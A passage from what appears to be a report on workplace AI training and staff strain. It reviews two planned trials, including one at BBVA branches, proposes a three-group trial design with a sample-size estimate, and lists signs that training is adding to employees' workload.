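Two trials in progress may help. In *Skills, Mindsets, and AI*, Giuntella and Stella (2026) plan to show US workers either a seven-minute video on prompting or a neutral video on the history of AI. Other participants will get either a lesson on seeing stress as useful or a neutral lesson about the brain. Everyone will then do a writing or coding task with AI available. The outcomes include confidence, well-being and health. However, seven minutes is very little training, and answers collected straight afterwards can't show an effect on burnout.

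The other trial is much closer to normal working life. *A Randomized Evaluation of the Impact of GenAI Training* (Roldan Mones, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 700 customer managers at about 300 branches of the bank BBVA in Spain and Mexico. All the managers keep access to the bank's AI tools, but only half of the branches get three hours of practical training at first. The rest get it about six months later. The planned outcomes include AI use, time spent on administrative work, customer satisfaction and sales, but not strain or working hours. If sales rise, it may therefore be unclear whether the managers saved time or worked longer hours.

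A trial of strain could use the same design with three groups of branches:

1. Staff have the AI tool and get no training until the trial ends.
2. Staff get ten hours of training, and their targets stay the same.
3. Staff get the same training, and their targets fall by 13 hours' worth of work.

Comparing the second and third groups would show whether protected time matters, which no study of training has yet tested. Before the training and after three, six and twelve months, everyone would record their workload, burnout and hours in the same way as for an AI rollout, and rate their confidence with AI. The researchers should record who drops out of the course and keep surveying them, because van Ingen's results show how much dropouts can matter.

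Roldan Mones calculates that about 350 people at 150 branches in each group are enough to detect an effect of 0.23 standard deviations. Three groups of that size would need about 1,050 people at 450 branches. On a workload scale with a standard deviation of 20 points, the trial could detect a difference of about 5 points. A smaller employer can't run a trial that large, but it can stagger the training between teams, just as it can stagger a rollout.

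### Signs that training is adding to the load

Evening learning is the easiest problem to spot, because most online courses record when people log in. If half of the lessons take place after six o'clock, staff are probably not getting the protected time set aside in their calendars. Some people with children or a long commute may prefer to learn in the evening, so the manager should ask first and give those who do the same number of hours off. The employer should look at login records, like other activity records, only for whole teams.

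Rising use with falling confidence is more worrying. Suppose 40% of a department uses the assistant every week in March and 80% in June, but the share who agree with "I can usually tell when its answer is wrong" drops from 70% to 45%. The usage figures alone would look like success. The drop in confidence may mean that people have become more realistic about what they can't judge. It may also come from less experienced new users, so the comparison should cover the same people both times. If their confidence keeps falling, they are probably relying on work they don't feel able to check. Asking whether they agree with "I could still do this task without AI" helps show whether they are also losing trust in their own skills.

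Other signs of overload can include the busiest teams having the lowest completion rates, the same two colleagues answering everyone's questions and finishing their own work late, or staff clicking through a course in a third of the intended time just before the deadline. Reminders would add to the pressure in all of these cases. It is better to postpone the next module, ask staff which duties got in the way, and take those off their list before setting a new date.
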